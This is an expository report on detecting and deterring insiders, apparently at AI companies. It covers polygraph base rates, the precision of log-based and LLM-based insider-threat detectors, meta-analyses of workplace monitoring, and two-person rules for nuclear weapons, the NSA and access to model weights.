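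The US government faced this problem with polygraphs long before it had AI monitors. A polygraph, or lie detector, records heart rate and other bodily responses while an examiner asks questions. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) examined whether the test could screen employees for spies, and estimated its accuracy from 57 studies. All 57 concerned specific incidents, mostly mock crimes. It is easier to ask clear questions about a specific incident than about a whole career.

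The review worked through an imaginary group of 10,000 employees that includes 10 spies. An examiner can set the test to fail people readily or only on strong signs of lying:

| Setting | Spies who fail | Innocent people who fail | Spies who pass | Innocent people who pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive | 8 | 1,598 | 2 | 8,392 |
| Strict | 2 | 39 | 8 | 9,951 |

With the sensitive setting, one in 200 people who fail is a spy. The strict setting raises that to about one in 20 and classifies more than 99.5 percent of employees correctly, but it misses eight of the ten spies.

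Even these figures overstate how well the polygraph is likely to work. They assume an accuracy index of 0.90, meaning the test would rank a randomly chosen liar as more suspicious than a randomly chosen truthful person 90 percent of the time. The median in the laboratory data was 0.86, and the National Research Council expected accuracy in real screening to be lower still. It concluded that agencies should not rely on the test to screen employees, though the test might deter some violations and prompt some confessions. The Energy Department, whose laboratories featured heavily in the review, later cut the number of employees covered by its polygraph program from more than 20,000 to between 2,000 and 2,500, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy*.

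Agencies have since found new uses for the polygraph. In April 2025 the FBI confirmed that it was using polygraphs to look for employees who leaked to the press, and the Department of Homeland Security and the Pentagon were also turning to them, according to Michigan Public's *The FBI and other agencies are using polygraphs to find leakers* (2025). Intelligence agencies already required people to take a test every few years to keep their clearances. That October, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported a draft Pentagon plan to introduce random tests.

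By September 2026, investigators looking into leaks had given polygraph tests to roughly 50 members of the Joint Staff, the headquarters staff that supports the most senior US military officers (Loving (2026), in *Pentagon Puts Roughly 50 Joint Staff Members Through Polygraph Tests*). That is about 3 percent of the staff, which Deccan Chronicle's *50 US Military Officials Face Lie Detector Tests Over Leaks* (2026) puts at 1,500 to 2,000 people. CBS News' *Top military officials faced polygraphs over leaks of sensitive information* reports that the leaks concerned weapons stockpiles and that some of the highest-ranking officials in the military took the test.

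A leak hunt starts from a much higher base rate than screening does, because investigators know that somebody leaked. Suppose exactly one of the 50 people was responsible. Using the error rates in the table, about eight innocent people would fail at the sensitive setting, and the leaker would fail four times out of five. A person who failed would have about a 9 percent chance of being the leaker, which is far better than one in 200 but a poor basis for ending a career. At the strict setting, a person who failed would be about as likely to be guilty as innocent, but the leaker would usually pass. If the leaker was not among the 50, everyone who failed would be innocent.

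Suspicion may distort polygraph results. The National Research Council cites evidence that truthful people can react the way examiners expect liars to react when others believe they are guilty. In *The Pentagon is using polygraphs to hunt leakers*, O'Neill (2026), who spent 27 years at the CIA, is wary of the certainty the tests appear to convey.

### How detectors read activity logs

Like a polygraph, most software that analyzes activity logs produces a score that someone must turn into a decision. Developers rarely have enough examples of real insiders to train it to recognize betrayal, so many train it on innocent activity instead and flag as suspicious any activity that doesn't fit the patterns it learned.

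*User-Based Sequential Modeling with Transformer Encoders for Insider Threat Detection* (Elbasheer and Akinfaderin, 2025) describes a detector that summarizes each work session as 35 features, many of them counts of how often the employee did something. A neural network learns to reproduce innocent employees' sessions from its internal summary of them. The larger its error in reproducing a later session, the higher that session's suspicion score.

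A language model can do the same with text. *How Reliable Are Explanations of Language Models That Detect Insider Threats?* (Angdembay, 2026) describes detectors that write out each employee's day as text and train the model on days with no recorded misuse. For each new day, the model estimates the probability *p* of each piece of text from the pieces before it. The day's score is the average of −log *p*. A piece with an estimated probability of 50 percent adds 0.7 to the total before averaging, and one with a probability of 1 percent adds 4.6. A high score means that the day was hard to predict, not necessarily that it was malicious.

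The score can depend on who the employee is, so two engineers who did exactly the same things could receive different scores. In Angdembay's simulated data, the text included calendar, job and personality details as well as actions. When the score counted all of the text, an insider's day of misuse outscored one of the same person's ordinary days 68 percent of the time. Counting only the actions raised this to 85 percent. The details still affected the score, because the model read them before it scored the actions. When Angdembay attached another person's details to an unchanged list of actions, the model predicted those actions less accurately.

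Instead of training a detector, an employer can ask a general-purpose model to flag suspicious log entries. Gelman, Hastings and Kenley (2025), in *An Ethically Grounded LLM-Based Approach to Insider Threat Synthesis and Detection*, gave two models 381 ordinary log entries and four that showed insider activity. Both models found all four in each of three runs. Claude Sonnet 3.7 also flagged 35 to 42 of the ordinary entries, so about 9 percent of its flags were correct. GPT-4o flagged 165 to 174 ordinary entries, so about 2 percent of its flags were correct. In a separate run with no insider activity, Sonnet flagged 45 of 385 entries.

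Newer models do better, but results vary widely between models. *OrgForge-IT* (Flynt, 2026) tested ten models on a simulated company. In the period before anyone had misbehaved, most of them flagged one of 48 innocent employees, while Llama 3.3 70B flagged 39. In one scenario, an insider phoned a colleague and then logged in to the colleague's account. All ten models linked the call to the login, but eight also judged the colleague suspicious. The other two, Claude Opus 4.6 and Devstral 2, cleared him, partly because he had been working normally on his own device that day.

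### From benchmark scores to a real workforce

Published results often look far better than these. Elbasheer and Akinfaderin report that their detector caught 99.4 percent of harmful insiders and wrongly flagged 5.7 percent of innocent people, so that 94 percent of the people it flagged were harmful. But harmful insiders made up almost half of their test group, which contained 174 of them and 210 innocent people. They built the group from CERT, a collection of simulated company logs from Carnegie Mellon University that most researchers in this field use. One release of CERT has 4,000 employees, of whom five are harmful. At the published error rates, the detector would flag those five and about 228 innocent people, so only about 2 percent of the people it flagged would be harmful.

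The detection rate may not hold after the change either. *A Bayesian Correlated Equilibrium for Early Insider-Threat Detection* (2026) trained a detector of this type with five harmful insiders among 4,000 people. The detector missed all of them in one set of runs and 95 percent in another. The paper's own method acted against up to 28.3 percent of the harmful insiders before any data left the company, and against 1.54 percent of innocent people. At those rates, it stops an average of 1.4 of the five insiders in time and flags about 62 innocent people. The comparison may favor the paper's method, because its designers also built the simulation that generated the insiders' behavior.

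Employers can usually reduce false alarms if they accept missing more insiders. Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, tested this tradeoff on a release of the CERT dataset with about 1,000 staff. Alerting on any unusual behavior found 89 percent of the insider attacks but raised 291 false alarms a day. When the software raised an alert only after combining several signals about the same person, it found just under half of the attacks and raised between 1.5 and 5.4 false alarms a day. A small security team could check five alerts a day but would be overwhelmed by 291.

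Detectors probably do better on CERT than they would in a real company. CERT's simulated employees follow fixed, repetitive rules (Yu, Ma and colleagues, 2025, *Chimera*), so few of them have the odd but innocent days that cause false alarms. Its insiders also follow scripts, and a detector can succeed by recognizing the script. Yu and colleagues used AI agents to simulate the staff of three more varied organizations. On a score that combines precision and detection, where 1 is perfect, existing detectors averaged 0.83 on these simulations and 0.99 on CERT.

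The dataset is also dated, because it simulates logins, emails, file use and web browsing from 2010 and 2011, and it contains no instructions to AI agents. A laboratory's real logs might contain evidence that CERT lacks, which would help a detector, or more unusual but innocent activity, which would hurt it. Outside researchers can rarely test this because companies seldom release real logs, which contain a lot of private and confidential information.

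Canale ran the same kinds of software on real login records from Los Alamos National Laboratory, where a team of testers had staged attacks. The software found almost none of the attacks at a tolerable rate of false alarms. This test was unusually hard because the software had only one type of log to work with. Even so, results on CERT may not carry over to a working laboratory.

Some common measures hide these problems. A model that flagged nothing would have been 99 percent accurate on the data Gelman and colleagues used, while missing every insider entry. *Signal Decomposition Reveals Structure in Insider Threat Detection under Sparse Temporal Data* (2026) recommends judging detectors mainly by how precision changes as they catch more insiders. A buyer could ask how many innocent people the product would flag each week in a company of the same size.

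### When a second check rescues the result

Defenders of monitoring can accept these figures, because an alert doesn't have to prove guilt if it only prompts a closer look. Spending half an hour on each of the laboratory's 1,250 false flags a year would take about 625 hours, roughly a third of one investigator's time. Spending a full day on each would take five full-time investigators.

A second check can improve the precision enormously if its mistakes are independent of the first one's. Each independent flag multiplies the odds of guilt by *d*/*f*, which is 90 when a check catches 90 percent of insiders and flags 1 percent of innocent people. In the laboratory of 5,000, the odds that a randomly chosen employee is a harmful insider are 2 to 4,998. One flag raises them to about 1 to 28, and a second raises them to about 3 to 1:

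| Stage | Harmful insiders still flagged | Innocent people still flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| First check | 1.8 | 50 | 3.5% |
| Second check, independent | 1.6 | 0.5 | 76% |
| Second check that repeats half of the first one's false positives | 1.6 | 25 | 6% |

The last row shows how much the results depend on the checks being independent. If an engineer's downloads look unusual because the engineer has just changed projects, a second program reading the same logs will probably flag them too. Asking the project's manager whether the engineer needed the files adds new information, and so does checking where the files went.

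In a simulated technology company, Canale found that adding a language model as the second check removed about 90 percent of the false alarms but also discarded all the alerts for 31 to 44 percent of the attacks that the earlier software had detected. If it did the same in the laboratory of 5,000, about five innocent people and one insider would still be flagged, for a precision of 17 to 20 percent.

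Checks that begin with a suspicious case can be much more precise, because real threats are more common among such cases. *GenAI-Driven Threat Detection with Microsoft Security Copilot* (2026) reports on a detector that examines security incidents already under investigation. Customers graded 1,088 of its alerts and judged 80.1 percent correct. Most of these cases involved outside attackers, and customers graded only a small share of the alerts, so the figure can't be applied directly to staff.

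Doctors use imperfect screening tests in the same way, following a positive result with a more accurate test. The National Research Council noted that the polygraph has no such follow-up test, and advised agencies to treat a failed polygraph only as a reason to investigate, never as grounds for action against an employee. It saw good theoretical reasons to combine several kinds of screening but found no serious studies of doing so. A second check also can't find insiders the first one missed, because only people the first one flagged are checked again.

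Deterrence needs less precision than detection, because someone tempted to steal has reason to hesitate if stealing makes a flag much more likely, even when most flagged people are innocent. On the polygraph's sensitive setting, a spy has an 80 percent chance of failing and an innocent person has a 16 percent chance. That gap might deter a would-be spy who knew about it, although 99.5 percent of the people who fail are innocent. But investigators must then clear the innocent quickly. If everyone who fails loses their access, nearly all of the people punished are loyal staff, and being honest protects them less.

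## What workplace studies show about behaviour under monitoring

Monitoring can deter only people who know about it, so its effect depends on how they react. Psychologists and economists have studied those reactions in ordinary workplaces since the 1980s, and their results seem to conflict. On average, monitored employees work no better than others, report more stress and may break more rules. But when employers have monitored one offense, such as stealing cash from customers' bills, that offense has usually become less common.

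### Average effects

Two research teams published meta-analyses in 2022, each combining the results of dozens of earlier studies. Daniel Ravid and colleagues covered 94 samples with 23,461 people. They found no evidence that electronic monitoring improves performance, but found that it increases stress whatever form it takes. *The impact of electronic monitoring on employees' job satisfaction, stress, performance*, by Siegel, König and Lazar, covered 70 samples and had similar results. It also covered misconduct, which included working slowly on purpose, wasting the employer's resources and humiliating coworkers.

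They report each effect as a correlation, *r*, which is 0 when monitoring and the outcome are unrelated and 1 or −1 when they are perfectly related. The last column below converts *r* into the chance that a randomly chosen monitored employee scores higher than a randomly chosen unmonitored one, so 50 percent means no difference. The conversion assumes that the two groups are the same size and that scores in each follow a bell curve.

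| Outcome | Samples | *r* | 95% confidence interval | Chance that the monitored person scores higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job satisfaction | 16 | −0.10 | −0.16 to −0.04 | 44% |
| Stress | 34 | 0.11 | 0.05 to 0.17 | 56% |
| Performance | 32 | −0.01 | −0.06 to 0.03 | 49% |
| Misconduct | 11 | 0.09 | 0.02 to 0.16 | 55% |

These effects are small. Monitoring accounts for about 1 percent of the differences in stress between people, so an employer who introduced it might not notice any change.

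Workplaces also differ widely from these averages. Siegel's team estimates that the true correlation between monitoring and misconduct has a standard deviation of 0.16 across studies. If the correlations follow a bell curve, about 95 percent of them lie between −0.22 and 0.40. Monitoring could therefore be associated with less misconduct at some companies and more at others.

The misconduct figure is also weak evidence that monitoring causes misconduct. All but one of those studies took place outside the laboratory, and they relied on employees to report their own behavior or their coworkers'. A company with a lot of misconduct has more reason to install monitoring, which would produce the same correlation even if monitoring had no effect.

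The effect of monitoring on stress is similarly uncertain. The correlation between the two was 0.16 in field studies but zero in laboratory studies. Siegel and colleagues think that laboratory studies probably underestimate the effect, which is plausible because some last only minutes. In one, undergraduates put wooden pegs in a box for five minutes. But field studies may overestimate the effect, because employers monitor call centers more than most workplaces, and call-center work may be stressful even without monitoring.

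The evidence on performance has changed as researchers have added studies. *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Digital Surveillance of Workers* (Ravid, White and colleagues, 2020), a preliminary analysis of 73 samples, found that monitored people did slightly better at their main tasks (*r* = 0.11). The larger 2022 analysis did not support that finding.

An average near zero more likely means that monitoring helps performance in some jobs and harms it in others than that it rarely has any effect. Kalischko and Riedl (2021), in *Electronic Performance Monitoring in the Digital Workplace*, counted nine studies in which monitoring improved performance, four in which it made performance worse and seven in which it had no effect. The results for commitment to the employer were much more negative. Nine studies found a decrease and one found an increase. For trust, five found a decrease and three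 an increase. A count like this gives small studies as much weight as large ones, so it is better evidence that results vary than of how large the effects are.

### When employers monitor one offense

A restaurant server can steal by moving a drink that one customer has paid for onto the bill of another who ordered the same thing, then pocketing the difference. *Cleaning House* (Pierce, Snow and McAfee, 2013) studied software that checks for this and five similar tricks. Five US restaurant chains installed it at 392 restaurants. The installation dates depended on the vendor's schedule, not on how much theft each restaurant had, so the researchers could compare restaurants that had the software with those still waiting.

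The vendor also ran the software on sales records from before managers received any alerts. Because the same software counted suspected thefts before and after the alerts began, the two periods are comparable.

Suspected theft fell by 22 percent, or about $24 a week at each restaurant. The fall grew from $7 a week in the first month to $48 in the third, though not every restaurant had three months of data. Weekly revenue rose by $2,975, or about 7 percent, more than 100 times the fall in suspected theft. Servers may have worked harder for tips to replace the income they had made from theft. The vendor had tuned the software to flag only the most blatant cases, so it may also have deterred a lot of theft that it could not prove.

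Most of the improvement came from existing staff changing their behaviour. Servers with a record of suspected theft were more likely to leave than other servers, but seldom within two weeks of an alert, so most of them probably left by choice. Managers were reluctant to fire people because training replacements is expensive, and many told staff about the software instead. The 2015 version of *Cleaning House* also attributes the results mainly to changed behaviour. A monitor can therefore deter people even if it misses most offences and managers rarely punish anyone.

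Hospitals have had similar success with hand washing, which staff neglect more often through carelessness than dishonesty. *Motivating Process Compliance Through Individual Electronic Monitoring* (Staats, Dai and colleagues, 2015) examined a system that uses radio tags to record whether caregivers clean their hands when they should. The data covered 71 units in 42 hospitals and more than 20 million occasions for hand washing over three and a half years. Units started using the system at different times, which helped the researchers separate its effect from general trends.

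Hand washing increased considerably after monitoring began. The gains grew for almost two years and then slowly shrank. They were larger in units where staff already had strong norms about hand washing, so monitoring seems to have reinforced good habits more than it replaced them.

After monitoring stopped in nine units, hand washing there fell below its original level. Staff may have come to see hand washing as something they did for the monitor. But the units were not chosen at random, and bad management might have led a unit both to drop the monitoring and to neglect hygiene. Whatever the cause, *What studying hand-washing is teaching about compliance*, Washington University in St. Louis' account of the same research, warns managers that they cannot "monitor and forget," and an employer should not assume that good habits will last after monitoring ends.

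Vaisman, Bannerman and Matelski (2020), in *Out of sight, out of mind*, compared electronic records of hand washing with checks by human auditors and found that being watched by people also affected hand washing only for a limited time.

Daniel Nagin and colleagues studied the opposite change, from stronger checks to weaker ones, in a field experiment published in 2002. It involved 768 employees of a US telemarketing company who phoned people to ask for charitable donations, according to MIT Sloan Management Review's *Rational Cheaters vs. Intrinsic Motivators*. Some callers reported pledges that nobody had made, and the company caught them by phoning the supposed donors. The company varied how many of these false pledges it told callers it had found, which changed how closely they thought it was checking.

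When the checks seemed to weaken, some callers cheated much more, but many did not take advantage. Those who did tended to see the company as unfair or uncaring, according to a summary by the Innovation Growth Lab. This supports checking on people who would otherwise cheat, but it also suggests that fair treatment might prevent some of the cheating. The researchers could not tell from a correlation whether the cheating or the low opinion of the company came first, since employees who cheat may want to believe that their employer deserves it.

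Monitoring one offense can also lead people to commit another. When US rules required truck drivers to record their hours electronically, drivers broke the limits on working hours less often. But Scott, Balthrop and Miller (2021) found in *Unintended responses to IT‐enabled monitoring* that some of them drove less safely, for example by speeding, probably to cover the same distance in fewer hours. Similarly, an engineer at an AI company who knows that software records every file transfer could photograph a screen instead.

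### When monitoring backfires

Ethan Bernstein's 2012 study of a mobile phone factory in southern China shows how close observation can reduce output. Students working undercover on the production lines found that workers had invented faster methods but hid them when managers were watching, because following the official procedure was easier than explaining the changes. Bernstein then put curtains around a few lines, and their output rose by 10 to 15 percent.

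The curtains hid how the workers did their jobs, but managers could still count the finished phones. An employer who can measure results well has less need to watch every step. Results are harder to measure in AI research, where a month of careful work may show only that an idea is wrong.

Chase Thiel and colleagues found evidence that monitoring can also encourage rule-breaking. They surveyed more than 100 US employees, and those under monitoring were more likely to take unapproved breaks, damage property or steal office equipment. In a follow-up experiment, they gave about 200 people a chance to cheat on a set of tasks and told half of them they were under electronic surveillance. The half who were told this cheated more.

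Thiel's explanation is that monitored people feel less responsible for their conduct because someone else is policing it. The effect was weaker among people who thought their employer treated them fairly. The experiment is better evidence of cause and effect than the survey, but its participants had little to lose by cheating. An engineer who could lose a career might react differently. Siegel's average for misconduct already includes this study, so the study does not independently support that figure.

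Armin Falk and Michael Kosfeld showed in 2006 that control can make people less generous. In their experiment, one student played an employee with 120 points, and another played the employer. Each point the employee gave up was worth two to the employer. Before the employee chose how much to give, the employer could either require a minimum or leave the choice open. In the version with a minimum of 10 points, employees gave about 23 points when the employer left the choice open and about 17.5 when the employer required the minimum. Many of them said they took the requirement as a sign of distrust.

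Later experiments found a smaller effect. Anthony Ziegelmeyer and colleagues repeated the study with 476 students and reported in 2012 that the resentment was usually too weak to outweigh the benefit of control. The game also tests a required minimum, not surveillance, so it is best read as a warning that control may reduce workers' goodwill, particularly when it guarantees the employer very little.

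People may resent being monitored by software even more than by a human supervisor. Rachel Schlund and Emily Zitek reported four experiments in 2024 in which people felt they had less autonomy when an algorithm monitored them than when a person did. In one, participants thought up ideas for a theme park. Those who believed AI was monitoring them produced fewer ideas, and more than 30 percent criticized the monitoring, compared with about 7 percent of those who believed a person was doing it. People objected less when they heard that the algorithm would be used to help them improve rather than judge them.

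OpenAI's argument that humans see only problematic agent sessions may therefore reassure employees less than the company hopes. But Schlund and Zitek's participants did short tasks for strangers. An OpenAI engineer might well prefer an automated reader to a colleague who could gossip.

### Why the results differ

The most likely explanation is that the successful monitors check for a single act that everybody recognizes. Restaurant servers know the software detects theft, so they can avoid being flagged by not stealing. But a researcher whose employer scores "unusual" activity can keep that score low only by working in a more ordinary way.

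The choice of studies for the averages makes the conflict look larger than it is. Siegel and colleagues left out studies of hand washing because, unlike most work, it is a single, well-defined behavior, so their average for performance omits one of monitoring's clearest successes.

Studies of task difficulty support this explanation. Kalischko and Riedl list seven in which monitoring helped performance less, or harmed it more, when the task was hard. Studies of call centers are also consistent with it. In Devasheesh Bhave's *The Invisible Eye?* (2014), workers whose employer assessed them more often had higher call quality. Call quality is a fairly clear standard, and the assessors themselves were scoring it.

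Monitoring is more invasive if it covers more of what people do, identifies individuals instead of groups, or gives people less control over it. In a 2020 analysis, Ravid and colleagues found that more invasive monitoring was correlated with worse performance (*r* = −0.22), although this result came from only six samples and the true effect could be close to zero. Employees with more control over their monitoring tended to think it was fairer (*r* = 0.26).

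Evidence is mixed on whether stating the purpose of monitoring improves performance. In the same analysis, monitoring for safety or record-keeping was associated with better performance of people's main tasks (*r* = 0.20), while monitoring with no stated purpose had no clear effect. An explanation might help because it tells people which behavior the employer cares about. But Siegel's team found no clear difference in performance between monitoring with and without a stated purpose.

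In Ravid's 2020 figures, monitoring aimed at the person, such as cameras or location tracking, did better than monitoring aimed at the task, such as software that tracks typing speed. The correlations were 0.19 and 0.01. This is evidence against the idea that narrow monitoring of the job itself works best. However, some of the person-focused systems may have served safety purposes, as police body cameras do, and the researchers did not separate the effect of the monitoring's purpose from the effect of its target.

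Transparency, meaning how much employees know about the monitoring, improves attitudes. In the 2020 analysis, it correlated with greater job satisfaction (*r* = 0.38) and a stronger belief that the employer was fair (*r* = 0.22). Only two studies had tested whether it improved task performance, and only two whether it reduced stress, so an employer that gives staff full notice, as some laws require, should not count on either benefit.

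Siegel's team found that monitoring had a much stronger link with stress when the system gave employees feedback (*r* = 0.27) than when it did not (*r* = −0.02). The link with lower job satisfaction was also stronger with feedback. Frequent feedback reminds people that someone is measuring their performance, and employers may be more likely to provide it in jobs with demanding targets. Where monitoring came with performance targets, its correlation with job satisfaction was −0.25.

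More recent evidence casts doubt on whether better communication would solve the problem. *An expanded view on electronic monitoring* (Siegel, König and Jörg, 2025) reports a survey of several hundred blue-collar workers at 29 German organizations, who said which of 15 kinds of monitoring their employer used. Those who reported more kinds were more stressed, whether they thought the purpose was to control them or to help them develop. Having a supervisor who consulted them made no clear difference, nor did having an influential works council, an elected employee body that German employers must involve before introducing monitoring systems.

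The survey was voluntary and took place at one point in time, so it cannot show that monitoring caused the stress. It is still a useful check on laboratory experiments in which participants are happier after having some say in how the experimenter monitors them. Even with a considerate supervisor, a factory worker may have little influence over a decision made by managers two levels up.

No study in either meta-analysis compares similar groups of employees under narrow and broad monitoring. An AI company could run that experiment by monitoring exports of model weights across the whole company, adding broad behavior scoring for half of its teams, and comparing resignations, requests for help and how often people make security mistakes in planted tests. So far, the advantage of narrow monitoring is a reasonable inference from studies that also differ in many other ways.

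### Researchers, soldiers and spies

The people in these studies differ from AI researchers. The samples in Siegel's 2022 analysis had an average age of 28.6, most of the studies took place in the United States, and half of them date from 2009 or earlier. Field studies concentrated on call centers, where workers follow a script and can see how their employer measures success. An AI researcher may spend a week on work that would not show up as progress on any dashboard.

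The hand-washing study is probably the best guide to carelessness in a laboratory. Researchers who leave passwords in shared files or skip a security check are more like busy nurses than thieves. Monitoring a few clearly defined mistakes could reduce them, but the company would have to keep up the effort for years. The evidence gives much less support to scoring everything researchers do, which could lead them to hide unconventional methods, as Bernstein's factory workers did.

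The stress figures matter more in deciding how much to monitor than in deciding whether to monitor. A small rise in average stress could be acceptable if the monitoring protects model weights, but it is harder to justify if the employer is collecting extra data only because the software makes it easy.

There is much less evidence from militaries. Soldiers are used to inspections, so extra monitoring may bother them less than it would bother software engineers. But some suspected thieves left the restaurants once stealing became harder, and soldiers can't resign as easily, so a resentful soldier may keep the same access until a contract ends. Still, drug-related removals from US nuclear forces fell after testing began, which fits the restaurant results.

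These studies offer almost no direct evidence about determined spies. Ravid's 2022 analysis covered 23,461 people. If harmful insiders were as common among them as in the hypothetical laboratory, with two among 5,000 staff, there would be about nine. Their behavior could change completely without noticeably affecting any of the averages.

The restaurant study is more relevant because it measures deliberate theft, but a spy's situation differs in ways that weaken deterrence. A server decides at every shift whether to steal, while a spy may need to decide only once. Servers who stole less could make up some of the lost income by earning more in tips, but an engineer who spies for a foreign government can't replace its payments by working harder. Even among servers, 78 percent of the suspected theft continued after monitoring began.

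Deterrence may still work on people who are tempted but undecided, including an engineer whom a foreign intelligence service has only begun to approach. They resemble the callers in Nagin's study who cheated only when the risk seemed low. These were also the callers who thought badly of their employer, and monitoring that staff see as unfair could make more people feel that way. Monitoring could therefore discourage many small breaches while giving a resentful employee a stronger reason to commit a serious one.

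## Two-person rules and when the second person fails

A two-person rule can stop a thief whom monitoring would not deter, because the thief cannot finish the theft alone. The second person also needs to judge only whether one particular act is right, which is easier than detecting which of 5,000 employees is disloyal.

### How the rule works

The US military applies a strict two-person rule to nuclear weapons. According to the US Air Force's *Air Force Nuclear Weapons Surety Program* (2020), the rule aims to limit and expose any opportunity for a lone person to do something wrong or unauthorized to a weapon. Both team members must be certified under the military's Personnel Reliability Assurance Program, trained for the task and able to "promptly detect an incorrect act". A passing clerk would not qualify, because they couldn't tell a correct connection from a wrong one. Two people with interim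 certification cannot form a team.

Team members must act at once to stop a mistake, and physical barriers add further protection. Some storage areas have two padlocks, and no one person is allowed to be able to open both. During certain maintenance work at missile sites, the crew closes a door with a numbered wire seal and checks the number with someone elsewhere when they fit the seal and again when they break it. The crew is not allowed to keep spare seals on site, which makes it harder to break a seal and replace it unnoticed.

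Launching a missile also takes two people. *Two-man rule* (Wellerstein, 2018) explains that the two launch keys in US silos are too far apart for one person to turn both in the short time allowed. Even a half-asleep officer is an obstacle to a colleague who wants to launch, because that officer must turn the other key.

Airmen must report a violation whenever one person alone could have tampered with a weapon, even if nothing suggests that they did. The Air Force can therefore measure how well the rule is working without waiting for sabotage. An AI company could likewise count how often one person alone could have copied a model's weights.

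### The NSA after Snowden

The National Security Agency (NSA) extended the two-person rule to computer administrators after Edward Snowden, a contractor, leaked its secrets in 2013. The agency's director told Congress that about 1,000 system administrators had access similar to Snowden's (The Washington Times, 2013). Dark Reading's *NSA Tests IT Access Control Restrictions* reported that he was considering requiring two people with comparable authority and experience to be present for highly sensitive access. Comparable authority matters because a junior technician may not dare to challenge a senior one.

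The agency then locked its server rooms and required people to enter them in pairs. It had about 15,000 sites to fix, according to Schneier on Security's *NSA Implements Two-Man Control for Sysadmins*. Three years later it had not finished. In a 2016 audit, the DoD Inspector General found unlocked server racks and other exposed equipment at three of the four sites visited. Anyone inside one of those rooms could have reached the machines if the other person looked away. The NSA had no guidance on managing keys, and it could not document how many people had held special access before it tried to reduce the number. The agency replied that it had made extensive progress in a short time.

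A second password is also weaker protection than a second person. In February 2014 the NSA told Congress that an employee had admitted typing his password into Snowden's computer, which let Snowden capture it. Snowden had earlier denied stealing passwords or tricking his colleagues. If the NSA's account is right, a system that required only two people's passwords might have accepted both from Snowden.

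### Approving access to model weights

Some AI companies already require several people to approve access to model weights. OpenAI said in 2024 that it did so, and in May 2025 Anthropic listed "two-party authorization" among more than 100 security controls it had introduced.

In a typical system of this kind, an engineer states which files they need, for how long and why. Software sends the request to an authorized colleague and blocks the engineer from approving it. If the colleague agrees, the software issues a temporary credential that expires when the work should be over. This safeguard depends on how well the software is protected, because an administrator who can change the approval policy without anyone else's agreement can remove the requirement for a second person.

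A company can also split the key that decrypts the weights, using a method that the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979. Software treats the key as a number, draws a random straight line that crosses the vertical axis at that number, and gives each of ten employees one point on the line. Any two employees can combine their points to find the line and the key, but one point alone reveals nothing because a line through it could cross the axis anywhere. Real systems make this strictly true by using arithmetic in which numbers wrap around, like hours on a clock. But servers normally have to decrypt the weights to run the model, so someone with enough control over those servers may be able to copy the decrypted weights without the key.

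Anthropic apparently didn't expect approvals to stop every insider. The month it announced these controls, it narrowed its security standard to exclude theft by sophisticated insiders, including some employees with access to systems that process the weights.

A two-person rule is safer when software picks the approver at random than when the requester chooses. Suppose one employee in 1,000 would knowingly help a thief. With random selection, the thief has a 0.1 percent chance of getting a willing approver. If the thief can choose among 20 approvers and knows whom to ask, the chance rises to about 2 percent (1 − 0.999^20). In practice the thief might have to approach several people to find a willing one, and any honest colleague could report it.

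### When both people miss the same thing

Honest approvers make mistakes too, and a second approver helps less if the two tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose each misses 5 percent of wrong acts. If their misses are independent, meaning that one person's miss doesn't change the chance of the other's, both will miss 0.25 percent of wrong acts (0.05 × 0.05).

But both may be tired at the end of the same night shift, or rely on the same faulty label. Let *m* be the share of wrong acts that each person misses, and *c* the share of those misses that come from a cause affecting both people. Then:

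share missed by both = *cm* + ((1 − *c*)*m*)²

The term *cm* is the chance that a shared cause makes both people miss the act. The term (1 − *c*)*m* is the chance that one person misses it for a separate reason, and squaring it gives the chance that both do so independently. If a fifth of misses share a cause, the result is 0.2 × 0.05 + (0.8 × 0.05)², which is 0.01 + 0.0016, or 1.16 percent. This is more than four times the figure for fully independent misses. Adding the terms counts a few cases twice, but too few to change the result at this precision.

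The same formula, with a cube in place of the square for three people, shows which improvements are worth most:

| Arrangement | Wrong acts missed by everyone, per 10,000 |
|---|---|
| One person | 500 |
| Two people, no shared causes | 25 |
| Two people, a fifth of misses shared | 116 |
| Three people, a fifth of misses shared | 101 |
| Two people, a tenth of misses shared | 70 |

Adding a third person barely helps, because whatever makes the first two fail usually makes the third fail too. Halving the number of shared causes of failure helps much more, for instance by having the approver work in a different team and consult a different record.

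The shares in this example are invented, and real ones are hard to estimate. Paté‐Cornell, Dillon and Guikema (2004), in *On the Limitations of Redundancies in the Improvement of System Reliability*, say that backup components rarely fail independently, although adding one generally still reduces the risk. Rowan (2015), in *A Perfect Record*, warns that the links between failures in nuclear weapon systems may be subtle, or may appear only in a severe accident. Analysts who multiply the probabilities of the individual failures would then underestimate the danger.

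### Double-checking in hospitals

Hospitals provide some of the best data on second checks, because nurses give thousands of doses and researchers can compare each one with the prescription. Many hospitals require two nurses to check certain medicines. *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (Koyama et al., 2019) reviewed 13 studies of this practice and rated three as good quality. One of the three found fewer errors with double-checking, one found no association, and the third measured only whether nurses followed the rule. Across the studies, nurses carried out between 52 and 97 percent of the required checks. None of the studies measured harm to patients.

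Westbrook, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors*, watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses at a children's hospital. Hospital policy required a double-check for 3,563 of those doses. In 92.5 percent of these, the check was "primed", meaning one nurse shared information that could influence the other, such as by announcing the dose before the other had worked it out. Only 36 doses, or 1 percent, got an independent check. The other 6.5 percent got an incomplete check or none.

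The study found no clear benefit from double-checks where policy required them. The odds of an error were 11 percent lower with a double-check than without one (odds ratio 0.89), but the 95 percent confidence interval ran from 0.65 to 1.21, so the data are compatible with a worthwhile reduction, no effect or a modest increase. Each check took an average of 6.4 minutes, or 107 hours per 1,000 doses.

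Results were better when nurses double-checked by choice. They did so for 416 of the remaining 1,577 doses, and the odds of an error were 29 percent lower. Perhaps nurses pay more attention when they ask for help because something worries them. They may also have asked for help mainly when the ward was quiet and errors were less likely anyway.

Neither result tells us much about independent checks, since so few were done. *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn’t Dissuade Providers From Using Them*, from the Institute for Safe Medication Practices, defends using such checks judiciously. To make a check independent, the second nurse should start from the original order and look at the first nurse's answer only afterward, according to *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*.

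Second checks of medication were "performative at best" on the children's wards observed in *Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety*. One nurse said of a repeated dose, "it was right on Wednesday, it's still right today". Staff had understandable reasons for not recalculating familiar doses, since they were short of time and saw little point in it.

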